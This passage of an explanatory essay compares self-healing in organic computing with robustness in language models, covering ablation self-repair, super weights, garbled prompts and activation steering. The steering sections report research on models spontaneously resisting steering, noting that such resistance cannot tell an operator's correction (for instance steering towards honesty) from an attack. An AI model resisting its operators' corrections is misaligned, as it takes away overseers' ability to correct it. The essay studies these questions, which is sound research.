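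In the worst case, recovery takes m + v + a cycles of this loop, where m is the largest number of tasks that any one processor competes for, v is the largest number of tasks related to any one task, and a is the number of cycles before a hormone expires. If a single processor fails while no other tasks are moving, m is instead the number of tasks it was running. In a sample calculation, Brinkschulte and colleagues assume a tenth of a second per cycle, at most two tasks per processor and up to eight related tasks. If hormones expire after, say, three cycles, recovery from a single failure takes at most 2 + 8 + 3 = 13 cycles, or 1.3 seconds. The bound is derived mathematically and holds only if the surviving processors have room for all the tasks.

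*Reducing the Communication Overhead of an Artificial Hormone System for Task Allocation* (Brinkschulte, 2013) gives a tighter bound. The system assigns at least one lost task to a new processor in every cycle, so it reassigns n lost tasks in at most n cycles. This bound excludes the expiry time, which brings the total for the same example to 2 + 3 = 5 cycles.

Brinkschulte also destroyed more and more processors in a simulated grid of 64 processors and 64 tasks. Each processor could run up to five tasks, so in principle 13 working processors were enough to run them all. The grid tolerated fewer losses when each processor could compete for only eight particular tasks, because processors with spare capacity could not always take over the missing tasks.

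A crash is also a fairly easy fault to heal, because a crashed processor stops sending messages. Nahar, Raj and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Reliability in Organic Computing Using Hormone Guard* that a faulty processor that keeps sending them can do more harm. If it sends a suppressor that is too strong, no processor runs the task. If the suppressor is too weak or missing, several processors run the same task.

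Their remedy is a guard in every processor. The guard sets any suppressor outside a preset range to zero. It also counts how many tasks each sender reports running, and if the number exceeds what a processor can run, it ignores all of that sender's hormones for the cycle. The original system recovers from crashes but not from false messages, so anyone who claims that a system is self-healing or robust has to specify which disturbances the claim covers.

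### A blueprint in every processor

A processor can take over a task only if it has a description of that task. *Artificial DNA* (Brinkschulte, 2018) puts a description of the whole application into every processor. This "DNA" is a list of standard building blocks, such as sensors, controllers and motors, with their settings and connections. The list for a vehicle that balances on two wheels has 20 blocks and takes up 188 bytes.

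Brinkschulte built such a vehicle with three small computers, each providing three processors. In one test, the processors showed the battery charge on a row of lights. Brinkschulte cut the power to one computer, which disabled three of the nine processors and darkened three lights. The other six processors rebuilt the display in less than 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to see the flicker.

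In a harder test, Brinkschulte cut the power to one computer while the vehicle was balancing, and the vehicle stayed upright. The motor commands are due every 15 milliseconds. Their timing was off by up to 10 milliseconds, which was within the usual variation.

However, the table of which block ran where makes this result less impressive. The computer that failed was running six blocks for speed and steering, while the other two ran every block of the fast loop that keeps the vehicle upright. The test therefore shows that six blocks can move to new processors while the vehicle is running, but not that the vehicle would survive losing its balancing loop.

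*Applying the Concept of Artificial DNA and Hormone System* (Brinkschulte and Fastnacht, 2019) compares this kind of healing with ordinary redundancy in cars. If a car has ten critical functions that each need one control unit, giving every unit its own backup takes 20 units, and the car still loses a function if a unit and its backup both fail. If the same 20 units can take over each other's tasks, any ten can fail without the car losing a function. This assumes that every unit can run every task, which was nearly true on the test vehicle because all three computers had access to the same sensors and motors. The assumption would not hold if, for example, a brake sensor were wired to a single unit.

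### Removing parts of a language model

Removing parts of a language model also harms its performance less than one might expect. These models are transformers, which consist of many layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to a running total. The model uses the final total to calculate a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

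A researcher can therefore estimate how much a part adds directly to a token's score, then remove the part and measure how far the score falls. Researchers usually remove a part by ablation, which means overwriting its output, for instance with its output for an unrelated prompt.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one layer's attention or feed-forward part at a time in a Google DeepMind model with seven billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. When they removed an attention part, the leading answer's score often fell by less than that part had contributed, because a later attention part contributed more and some later feed-forward parts that normally push the score down did so less. These changes were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. If a part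 there had added 2.0 to the score, removing it would lower the score by only about 0.6.

The model compensated for damage even though it was trained without dropout, a technique some developers use to switch off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to cope without them. This puzzled McGrath and colleagues, because a model in normal use never loses a layer and has no obvious need for such protection. They suggest that training itself may sometimes disable parts by accident, but they call this a conjecture.

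Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed smaller parts and used ordinary text. They ablated one attention head at a time (an attention part consists of several heads working in parallel) in several model families, often on a million tokens. They define self-repair as the expected fall in the score minus the actual fall. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by 0.2 when it is removed, the self-repair is 0.3.

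Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the model overcorrected and did better without the head.

Part of this self-repair is a side effect of how the model scales its running total. Before it calculates the scores, the model divides the total by a measure of the total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which enlarges whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this alone offset about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect.

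Another part of the self-repair came from small sets of neurons that normally cancel some of what the head adds. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, for a net effect of 0.3. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Different neurons did this on different prompts, and Rushing and Nanda doubted that a single mechanism would explain all the self-repair they saw.

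They also speculate that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that the earliest one may add a signal that the job is done to the running total. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head does the job instead. This idea is much closer to the hormone system, where a missing suppressor likewise leads another processor to take the job.

Rushing and Nanda's evidence comes partly from GPT-2 Small, on a task in which the model has to repeat the right name from a sentence. Some attention heads normally copy the name, and others, called backup heads, become important only when the first group is removed. When they gave the backup heads the input that the regular heads receive, the backup heads started copying names too.

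### Counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They found that the parts that seem to compensate for an ablation are already active in the undamaged model, where they oppose the part the researcher later removes.

The four models tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model judged whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in a single fact, so that one was true and the other false. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

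Ahmad and colleagues did not simply delete these core neurons. They changed the neurons' signal in steps, on a scale they call the dose, λ. In the undamaged model λ is 1. At λ = 0, a core neuron has the value halfway between its values for the true and the false statement, so it favours neither verdict. At λ = −1, it has the value that belongs to the opposite statement. At each dose they measured E, the amount by which a later unit, such as another neuron, supports the right verdict. Within this range E follows a straight line:

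E = own + γλ

The first term, own, is the support that the unit gives regardless of the core neuron's signal. The slope γ shows how strongly that signal changes the unit's support, and in which direction. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit that passes the signal on (positive slope) a relay, and one that works against it (negative slope) a counterweight.

Take an invented counterweight with own = 0.5 and γ = −2:

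| Core neuron's signal | λ | E |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | −1.5 |
| Half strength | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| None | 0 | 0.5 |
| Opposite | −1 | 2.5 |

The half-strength reading shows that the unit follows the same line throughout as the signal weakens. A true backup would stay at −1.5 until the signal fell below some level, and then start to rise. A researcher who looks only at the normal model and the one with no signal could mistake the unit's change from opposing the right verdict to supporting it for a rescue.

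To test the line, Ahmad and colleagues fitted it at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then took new measurements at 0.5 and −0.5. The line was typically off by about 9 per cent of the range of a unit's support. Of the 81 units that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

The slope also tended to be steeper where the core neuron's output weights matched the unit's input weights more closely. Anyone can calculate this match without running or damaging the model, which fits a fixed connection better than an emergency response.

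The evidence from these four models comes from only one true/false task with a one-word answer. The response levels off beyond λ = −1, and the linear relationship no longer holds. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not apply to the rest of the network.

In a separate check on GPT-2 Small and the name task, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. This is evidence against the idea that a backup head stays idle until something breaks. It doesn't rule out a "job done" signal, because a signal that weakens gradually could produce the same straight line.

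### Whether this is healing

The case against calling it healing has three premises, which match the three steps of the definition.

Nothing in the model detects a fault. A counterweight follows the same formula before and after the damage, and if an unusual prompt produces a weak signal in a healthy model, it reacts just as it would to a damaged neuron. The hormone system uses a very similar fixed formula, in which suppression is subtracted from a processor's own value, but it also has an expiry time, which distinguishes a weak suppressor from one that has stopped arriving. Nobody has found an equivalent in these language models.

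Nothing in these models locates the fault either. In the models with two core neurons, weakening both affected the later units more than weakening one. A counterweight's output therefore reflects how much of the signal is missing but doesn't identify the neuron that failed. In the hormone system, by contrast, each message carries the number of its task and its sender.

The third premise is that the model's response to damage does not persist. The weights stay fixed and the neuron stays damaged, so the same shortfall recurs on the next prompt. If a researcher restores the neuron's normal signal, the counterweight in the table returns immediately to −1.5. In the hormone system, by contrast, processor B keeps the brake sensor until the system next reviews which processor should run it.

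The third premise is the easiest to test. A researcher could ablate a core neuron and keep it ablated while the model judges a thousand separate statements in random order. If the system could heal, its scores would improve along the way. With fixed weights and no memory between statements, the average score on the last hundred should be no better than on the first hundred, apart from chance. The expected result is passive robustness, which is resistance to damage that comes from the system's fixed structure.

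A biologist might find this standard too strict. When someone loses blood, the vessels narrow and the heart beats faster, roughly in proportion to the fall in pressure. This reflex can keep the person alive even though it doesn't locate the wound. By the same reasoning, a model that keeps most of its score after damage has a valuable property, whether or not we call it self-healing.

This is a fair point about usefulness, and organic computing itself puts recovery ahead of mechanism. But the reflex and the closing of the wound are separate processes, so a steady blood pressure doesn't show a doctor that the bleeding has stopped. The distinction also helps predict what happens next. The brake sensor works as well as before once B takes over from A, but a model that has undergone ablation still has a damaged part and less margin for further damage.

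The counterweights may also be less useful than the word "compensation" suggests. Suppose the core neuron adds 4 to the margin by which the right verdict wins, and that contributions add up. With the counterweight from the table, losing the signal lowers the margin from 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 to 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. Without the counterweight, the margin would fall from 4 to 0. Measuring self-repair by the size of the fall, which is 2 instead of 4, would give a repair of 2, although the counterweight leaves the margin only 0.5 higher after the loss.

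Yet the counterweight improves the damaged model by only 0.5. The other 1.5 of the measured repair is there because the undamaged model started lower. If own were 0, the measured repair would still be 2, but the damaged model would gain nothing.

McGrath and colleagues had already described an extreme version of this in a toy example where a later part always cancels an earlier one completely. Removing the earlier part changes nothing, but only because it had no net effect to begin with.

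A comparison run without the counterweight avoids this error. E roughly provides this comparison because it measures how much of the margin disappears when a researcher overrides the unit's contribution. The damaged model therefore benefits from a counterweight only at doses where E is above zero. Ahmad and colleagues show four counterweights in detail, one per model, and E was above zero at some dose for each of them.

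### Weights that a model cannot lose

A model has almost no protection against some very small kinds of damage. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, removed a single weight from an early layer of Llama-7B, which has about seven billion weights. The model could no longer write meaningful text, and its average accuracy on a set of standard tests fell from about 70 to about 35 per cent, roughly what guessing would achieve. When they kept this weight and removed 7,000 other unusually large ones, accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

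This weight normally produces one extremely large activation. Manually restoring that activation recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, so the weight also affects accuracy in other ways.

The same network can thus be insensitive to the removal of thousands of large weights yet depend completely on a single one. Brinkschulte and colleagues deliberately avoided single points of failure, but ordinary training only lowers the loss of the intact network, and that loss includes no penalty for depending on a single weight.

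Software around the model could heal this kind of damage. It could store a checksum for each block of weights, recalculate the checksums at intervals and replace any block whose checksum has changed with a stored copy. This would detect, locate and repair the fault without anyone needing to know what the damaged weight does. Like the artificial DNA, the method relies on a description of the intact system kept apart from the working parts. It can't correct a fault that was already there when the developer stored the copy.

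### What an ablation survey can establish

Anyone with access to a model's weights could ablate its parts one at a time and list the results. This can reveal single points of failure among the parts and prompts tested. A large drop in performance shows that the model depends on that part for the task, provided the replacement value was reasonable.

The value to which an ablated neuron is set matters a great deal. Suppose a neuron has a value of 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner, so that 2 favours neither verdict. Many researchers ablate a neuron by setting it to 0, which in this example lies beyond the value for the false statement and is a dose of −2 on the scale of Ahmad and colleagues. For the true statement, this removes the neuron's signal and also pushes the model towards the wrong verdict.

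Rushing and Nanda also warn that ablation can put a network into a state that no real input would produce, where its behaviour may reveal little about normal use. They therefore advise against setting outputs to zero and recommend replacements closer to the model's normal values.

A small drop in performance is harder to interpret than a large one, because the removed part may be unimportant or later parts may have offset its loss. To tell these apart, a researcher has to remove several parts together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs and more than 178 million groups of three. Single weights form far too many pairs to test.

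A survey also applies only to the version of the weights the researcher tested, because an update can change which parts compensate for each other and which weights the model cannot lose.

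## Recovery from corrupted inputs and disturbed activations

A model with undamaged weights can still fail because its prompt is garbled or something alters its activations. Garbled prompts are common, since scanners misread letters, speech recognition drops words and people paste in the wrong text. Altered activations are rarer. A hardware fault may flip a single bit during a calculation, and according to *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), a study of such faults, the error can spread through later steps and change the answer without visible warning. People also alter activations on purpose to control a model's behaviour.

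The ablation experiments mostly measured the score of a single next token. A longer answer gives the model more room to recover, because each new token depends on the text so far. A model can write half a paragraph on the wrong subject, break off and start again. Whether such a restart counts as active robustness depends on what triggers it and whether the disturbance continues.

### Garbled prompts

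Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, tested five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on science questions, common-sense questions and questions about a short passage. They damaged the prompts in four ways:

- deleting words;
- replacing words with fillers such as "the" or "of";
- shuffling the letters inside words;
- inserting irrelevant sentences, such as "Fish swim."

The tests left the answer choices and the part of each passage that contained the answer undamaged. Accuracy fell steadily as the damage increased. Deletion and replacement did the most harm, and adding irrelevant sentences did the least.

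A model can sometimes answer a damaged prompt correctly without the missing words. One question was which skin surface produces the most heat when George rubs his hands. With half the text replaced, "warm", "rubbing" and "produce" remained, and the choices were dry palms, wet palms and palms covered with oil or lotion. A person could make a good guess from those words and choices alone.

The training data of large models also contains many typing errors, which could explain their tolerance. To rule this out, Garg and Beck trained two small transformers, with about 2 and 4 million parameters, only on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They then overwrote some of the numbers and had the models predict the next one. The larger model was right 95 per cent of the time with zeros in 10 per cent of the places, 67 per cent with zeros in 30 per cent, and 23 per cent with zeros in half. So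 some tolerance develops without training on damaged input. It helps that the sequences are at least 40 numbers long and highly redundant. If the step is constant, two intact neighbours are enough to work it out.

### Whether the model restores anything

Garg and Beck traced the damage by patching. They ran a damaged prompt, replaced the activations at some token positions in one layer with those from the clean prompt, and measured how much the correct answer's score changed. In the first layer of the larger of the small models, patching a damaged position changed the score about 20 times as much as patching an intact one. A few layers later, patching intact positions had the larger effect, and in the last layers nearly all the effect was at the final position, from which the model makes its prediction. The five large models showed the same shift, at a depth that varied with the task.

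Garg and Beck describe this as the movement of repair effects through the network. But a similar shift must occur in any transformer that uses its prompt, because information from earlier tokens has to reach the final position to affect the answer. Patching therefore shows where the effects of the damage are at each depth, but not that anything corrects them.

Another of their measurements is more telling. They compared the activations at the final position in the damaged and clean runs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In the small model, similarity stayed at about 0.95 through all the layers when the answer was right, and drifted down to about 0.40 when it was wrong. If later layers detected the damage and undid it, one would expect similarity to dip and then climb. The lack of a dip suggests that in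 the successful cases little of the damage ever reached the final position, which is passive robustness. (In the large models, similarity often failed to separate right answers from wrong ones, so this reading is less secure there.)

Developers can increase this tolerance. Garg and Beck trained the small model further on sequences in which zeros had replaced half the numbers. Before this training, damage to about 40 per cent of a sequence cut the model's accuracy to 50 per cent. Afterwards, it took 90 per cent damage to cut accuracy that far. Accuracy on clean sequences fell only from 99.9 to 99.7 per cent, but training with 90 per cent damage cut it to 60 per cent. The same kind of training helped Llama 3 8B, though the best level of damage depended on the task. In every case, people changed the weights before the disturbance, so the model did not adapt by itself.

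### Predicting failure before the answer

Passive robustness fails without warning, so Garg and Beck trained probes, small classifiers that read a property off a model's activations, to predict failure. They measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen prompt that the model will get wrong than to a randomly chosen prompt that it will get right. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1.

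A probe that only had to tell damaged prompts from clean ones reached an AUC of about 0.96 or more, even in the early layers. These models' activations thus contain a clear sign of damage, but the experiment does not show that the models use it.

Predicting failure was harder. A probe on the activations after the first layer, taken before the model had written anything, reached a mean AUC of 0.78. Flagging the 10 per cent of prompts it rated riskiest caught on average 2.6 times as many failures as flagging the same number at random. If 250 of 1,000 prompts were going to fail, the probe's 100 flags would catch about 65 of them, compared with 25 for a random choice. The other 35 or so flags would be false alarms, and the probe would miss about 185 failures.

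It is unclear what the probe measures, because the figure of 0.78 pools light and heavy damage. The probe may partly measure how badly garbled the prompt is, which a spelling checker could also do to some extent. Garg and Beck recognise this problem, and they tested prediction separately at each level of damage in the small models. Cosine similarity still reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.95, but calculating it requires the clean prompt, which an operator doesn't have.

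The probe may also be detecting how hard the question is. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used activations from undamaged prompts to predict whether a model's program would pass its tests, with an AUC of 0.88. Prompt length alone gave 0.66. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), surface features of the text predicted correct answers across different questions about as well as activations did. Anyone using such a probe should first measure how much it adds to simple predictors such as prompt length and surface features.

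Even a probe that only measures damage and difficulty could be useful. When it flags a prompt, the serving software could request a cleaner copy from the user or run a slower, more thorough check. This would put an engineered control loop, with a known quantity, a threshold and a response, around a network that has no such loop of its own.

### Steering a model off its topic

Activation steering adds a chosen direction d to a model's activations A, with a strength b:

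A ← A + b·d

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, used activation steering as a continuous disturbance. They asked everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, and added a direction associated with an unrelated topic at every token of the answer. Most of the directions came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large number of features, many with a recognisable subject. They set the strength for each feature so that a first attempt at an answer would score about 30 out of 100. A judge model scored the attempts and counted a new one only when the text explicitly started over.

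In one trial, the question was how to calculate probability, and the feature concerned positions of the human body. Llama-3.3-70B wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The score rose from 0 to 75 out of 100. The new answer lost the remaining points because it included an irrelevant reference to Snell's law, which describes how light refracts.

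Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 steered answers and improved in 3.8 per cent. Four smaller models improved in less than 1 per cent. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials, so the steering caused the restarts. Directions derived from Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of 3.6 per cent, which makes it unlikely that the sparse autoencoder was responsible.

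Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track after going off-topic raised the share of answers with restarts to 31.7 per cent and the share of improved answers to 14.8 per cent. About half of the restarts still brought no improvement, and the instruction did not make them more likely to succeed. Further training of a smaller Llama model on examples of self-correction had the same effect.

At these rates, the gain in utility is modest. Unsteered answers scored about 90, and the first attempts of the steered Llama-3.3-70B averaged 26, a loss of about 64 points. Even if every improved answer had gone from 0 to 100, restarts in 3.8 per cent of answers would have restored only 3.8 of those points on average, or 15 with the instruction. By contrast, the trust routing described earlier restored almost all of the sensor network's deliveries while the attack was still running. McKenzie and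 colleagues may have missed some recoveries, though, because their judge did not count answers that drifted back on topic without explicit acknowledgement. They tried a broader judge but dropped it because a human rater gave much lower scores to many of the answers it had rated as clear recoveries.

### What sets off a restart, and what follows it

A restart could come from an internal monitor that detects tampering or, more simply, from the model responding to the off-topic text it has already written. McKenzie and colleagues tested the simpler explanation by having a model continue, without steering, from the opening of an off-topic answer it had written under steering. It corrected itself in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, and about 95 per cent of the corrections improved the answer. Under steering, it corrected itself in 2 to 3 per cent of cases, and about 50 per cent of the corrections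 improved the answer.

The text alone can therefore trigger a restart. Steering made restarts rarer and less successful, the opposite of what one would expect if the steering itself triggered them.

This leaves open how the model stays on topic after a restart, since the steering continues. A few on-topic sentences may be enough to keep the next ones on topic. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues returned to 447 recoveries and, for each one, also had the steered model continue an on-topic passage written without steering and as long as the text after the correction.

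| Text that the judge scored, all written under steering | Mean score |
|---|---|
| An answer with nothing before it | 8.7 |
| A continuation of the supplied on-topic passage | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

The supplied passage accounts for roughly half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues do not establish what causes the rest. The model's own correction may be a better reminder of the task than a general passage, or it may activate a mechanism that counteracts the steering.

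Part of the gap could also come from how the cases were chosen. A case counts as a recovery only if the later attempt scored higher than the first, so the 54.5 is an average over known successes. The continuations of the supplied passage were not selected for success. Several fresh continuations from each correction would give a fairer comparison.

### Removing 26 features

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for parts of the network that contribute to restarts. They paired questions with the right answers and with answers to other questions, and found 26 features that differed between the two kinds of pair. Setting all 26 to zero reduced the share of improved answers from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent. Removing random features that were similarly active did not reduce it, which suggests that these 26 contribute to restarts.

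It is not clear that they act as a detector. About half were more active in off-topic text, and the rest showed no clear difference or the opposite pattern. Removing them also left most of the restarts in place.

In a repeat with 20 new questions, McKenzie and colleagues report that removing features cut recoveries by 30 to 45 per cent, but that range fits only their tests with subsets of the features. Removing all 26 features cut the recovery rate from 5.0 to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 24 per cent. With about 240 answers in each condition, that is 12 recoveries against 9, a difference that chance could easily produce.

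Detecting a disturbance also doesn't necessarily help a model resist it. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reports a concept that researchers have injected into its activations (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026). In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report steering, and the best did so in 95.5 per cent of steered trials, with no false alarms. Yet in all five models that they tested for resistance, steering towards a wrong answer worked more often after this training. In Qwen 2.5 32B, its success rate rose from 21 to 35 per cent. This was partly because strong steering had often made the untrained models produce gibberish, which doesn't count as the wrong answer.

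### Reasoning models

Llama-3.3-70B is not a reasoning model, which is a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Nobody seems to have repeated McKenzie and colleagues' experiment on a reasoning model. The closest evidence comes from experiments that edit the reasoning text.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took 600 mathematics problems that nine such models had all solved. They cut each chain of reasoning at one of five points, damaged it there, and let the same model continue eight times. The damage included random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, a wrong step and a false mathematical fact. Most models reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations for nearly every problem. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst.

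There is some evidence of an active mechanism here. Right after the damage, expressions of doubt such as "wait" became much more common, then returned to normal within about five sentences. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased the reasoning, which kept its content but removed most of the doubt, accuracy fell more consistently than it did with the wrong steps. Adding "Wait" after the damage generally improved accuracy, by about 20 percentage points when they had inserted the start of an unrelated chain early on, but mostly by a few points or less in other cases.

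Recovering from a paragraph of Wikipedia text made the models' reasoning about 50 to 670 per cent longer, not counting the paragraph itself. A test that checks only the final answers would not detect this increase.

Recovery may also depend on whether the model still has a statement of the task. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) inserted distracting reasoning and found that keeping the model's opening paragraph, which only restated the problem, raised average recovery above 83.5 per cent for all but two models. A controller similarly needs a desired value to compare with its measurements.

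None of this shows how reasoning models cope with steering, because an edit happens once and steering acts on every token. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) had little success in steering one reasoning model's answers. Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, found that a direction that controls an ordinary model does not transfer cleanly to its reasoning-trained counterpart. Neither result is evidence that reasoning models resist steering. In the second case, the direction may simply represent something else in the reasoning-trained model.

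### A disturbance or a correction

Operators can use steering to correct a model, for instance to make it more honest. The numbers that steering adds to the model's activations don't show who added them or why. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish a helpful intervention from an attack, so resistance that protects against attacks could also block helpful corrections.

A mismatch between the text and the question seems to trigger restarts, but it is a poor guide to whether an intervention is harmful. An attacker who steers a model towards complying with a dangerous request keeps it on topic, while an operator's clumsy correction may push it off topic. McKenzie and colleagues tested only harmless, unrelated topics, and they preferred concrete ones because models rarely treat abstract steering as abnormal. Their results therefore provide little evidence about attacks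 that matter.

In an organic system, people's commands reach the controller by a separate route with an assigned meaning. The software around a model can similarly record which steering the operator has authorised, and it can check the arithmetic independently of the model's answer. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes checksums, built into the attention calculation, that detect and locate flipped bits during live use with almost no delay. Such a check distinguishes a faulty multiplication from a correct one, which a reader cannot reliably do from the model's text.

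### A check for a deployer

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can test it with damaged prompts and set the threshold as a share of its score on clean ones. The clean runs also show how often the model restarts for no reason and how long its answers normally are.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses a grading scheme for disturbed reasoning that separates two kinds of success, which the final score alone would not distinguish. In a silent bypass, the model continues as if the error were not there. In a self-correction, the only one of the two that indicates active robustness, the model points out the error or continues with the right value.

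A steering test needs access to the activations. The tester can apply an unrelated direction throughout the answer, then repeat the trial and remove the direction halfway. If the model returns to its task only after the removal, it did not overcome the disturbance. An operator who relies on steering should run the same test with their own directions to see whether the model counteracts them.

The hard part is again testing the model without its recovery mechanism for comparison. One option is to suppress restarts. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) did this with a steering direction and found that models recovered from wrong answers slightly less often. Steering also disturbs the model, so the tester would also have to measure its effect on undisturbed tasks.

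Reasoning models need a different baseline. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found self-correction in roughly 21 to 55 per cent of their ordinary responses, against 3 to 15 per cent for comparison models. A restart under steering is therefore not enough to show recovery, so the tester has to show that restarts become more frequent or more successful than usual.

Measuring rare recoveries also requires many trials. At a true rate of 3.8 per cent, 500 answers would contain about 19 recoveries. A tester would need about 5,000 answers in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop to 2.8 per cent.

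## Self-organisation and emergence: order that nobody prescribed

Organic computing reserves the term self-organisation for changes to a system's parts and the connections between them. When a model breaks off an off-topic answer and starts again, it changes its text but not its parts or connections. Researchers in the field define self-organisation in several ways, though, and an AI system can meet one definition but not another.

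### Competing definitions

Tomforde and colleagues distinguish self-organisation from self-adaptation, in which a system changes only its parameters. A traffic-light controller that lengthens its own green phase is adapting. Controllers that connect to their neighbours to give drivers a run of green lights are self-organising, because they have formed new connections. Under this definition, one component may decide for all the others, as long as it is part of the system and decides while the system runs.

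Mühl, Werner and colleagues (2007) give a stricter definition in *On the Definitions of Self-Managing and Self-Organizing Systems*. They require a self-organising system to adapt without outside control, maintain a structure that serves its main function, and have no central point of failure. This excludes any system with a single scheduler. In *Measuring Self-organisation at Runtime*, Tomforde, Kantert and Sick find the ban on outside control too strict, because organic computing is meant to let users keep some influence.

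Schmeck counts controllers instead. A system with m largely autonomous elements and k control mechanisms has a degree of self-organisation of (k : m). If ten crossroads each have their own controller, the degree is (10 : 10), which Schmeck calls strongly self-organised. If one control room runs all ten, the degree is (1 : 10), or weakly self-organised. The system must also be adaptive, meaning it can recover without outside control. The terms are slightly muddled. Schmeck calls a system self-organised only if k is greater than 1, so the network with one control room counts as weakly self-organised but not as self-organised.

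The ratio describes how the system is built, so it stays the same whether the controllers reorganise the network every hour or never. Finding k requires inspecting the system's internals.

The field still uses the term "self-organising" loosely. ARCS's *Program for Thursday, March 26th* (2026) lists two talks whose abstracts use it. In one, drones arrange their landings through local exchanges with charging pads. In the other, a general-purpose solver assigns robots to teams in a factory cell. If one solver plans for the whole cell, as the abstract suggests, Mühl and colleagues would count only the drones as self-organising.

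### Emergence is a separate property

De Wolf and Holvoet (2005), in *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation*, complain that many authors treat the two words as synonyms. They define emergence as coherent order at the level of the whole system that arises over time from interactions between the parts. This order is new compared with the parts, and no part explicitly represents it. A traffic jam is an example, since it persists while cars enter and leave it, and no driver plans it.

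In their definition, self-organisation is a process in which a system acquires and maintains structure without outside control. Self-organisation and emergence can each occur without the other. If a group of robots elects a leader and the leader draws up a complete plan for who works with whom, the group has organised itself, but the resulting order isn't emergent because the leader has a representation of all of it.

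De Wolf and Holvoet allow a self-organising system to take in data from outside, but not instructions. In their example, a computer may count as self-organising if it installs the driver for a newly connected device itself, but not if the user has to install it. This distinction is hard to apply to a language model, because its prompt contains both data and instructions in the same text.

### Counting order in bits

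Moez Mnif and Christian Müller-Schloer proposed a measure of emergence based on entropy, and Richter sets out the steps. The observer picks an attribute that every element has, counts the share p<sub>j</sub> of elements with each value, and calculates the entropy:

H = Σ p<sub>j</sub> · log₂(1 / p<sub>j</sub>)

Emergence is the highest possible entropy minus the current entropy, E = H<sub>max</sub> − H. Dividing E by H<sub>max</sub> gives a value between 0 and 1.

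Suppose eight agents can use eight radio channels. At first each agent has its own channel, so every channel's share is 1/8 and the entropy is H = 8 × 1/8 × 3 = 3 bits, the maximum. Later four agents use channel 2 and the other four use channel 7, so H = 2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1 bit. Order has grown by 2 bits of a possible 3, so relative emergence is 2/3. Finding out which channel an agent is on now takes one yes-or-no question instead of three.

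Whether the agents are better off depends on what they use the channels for. If they all transmit at once, four agents on one channel will interfere with each other, and the even spread was better. If they need to hear one another, sharing channels may help. In Richter's chicken cage, order meant that the chickens were crowding together, so the controller intervened to lower the emergence value. A tester therefore needs to measure utility separately from emergence.

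The figure doesn't show where the order came from either. An operator who types in the channel numbers produces the same 2 bits. Richter therefore counts order as emergent only if it developed without outside intervention, and someone has to establish that by other means.

The result also depends on which attribute the observer chooses and how finely the observer divides it. If the observer of the eight agents records only whether a channel is in the lower half (1 to 4) or the upper half (5 to 8), four agents are in each half both before and after the change. The entropy is 1 bit both times, so the measurement shows no growth in order. Richter makes a similar point with nine balls in two colours. The colour entropy is 0.991 bits when five balls are one colour and four are the other, and 0.503 bits when the split is eight and one, wherever the balls lie.

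Researchers disagree on whether emergence rises or falls when entropy decreases. According to Tomforde and colleagues, Gershenson and Fernandez measure emergence by entropy itself and treat a decrease in entropy as self-organisation. For the eight agents, emergence measured this way falls from 3 bits to 1, while Mnif and Müller-Schloer's measure rises from 0 to 2. Anyone who reports a degree of emergence therefore has to give the formula.

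### Measuring reorganisation from messages

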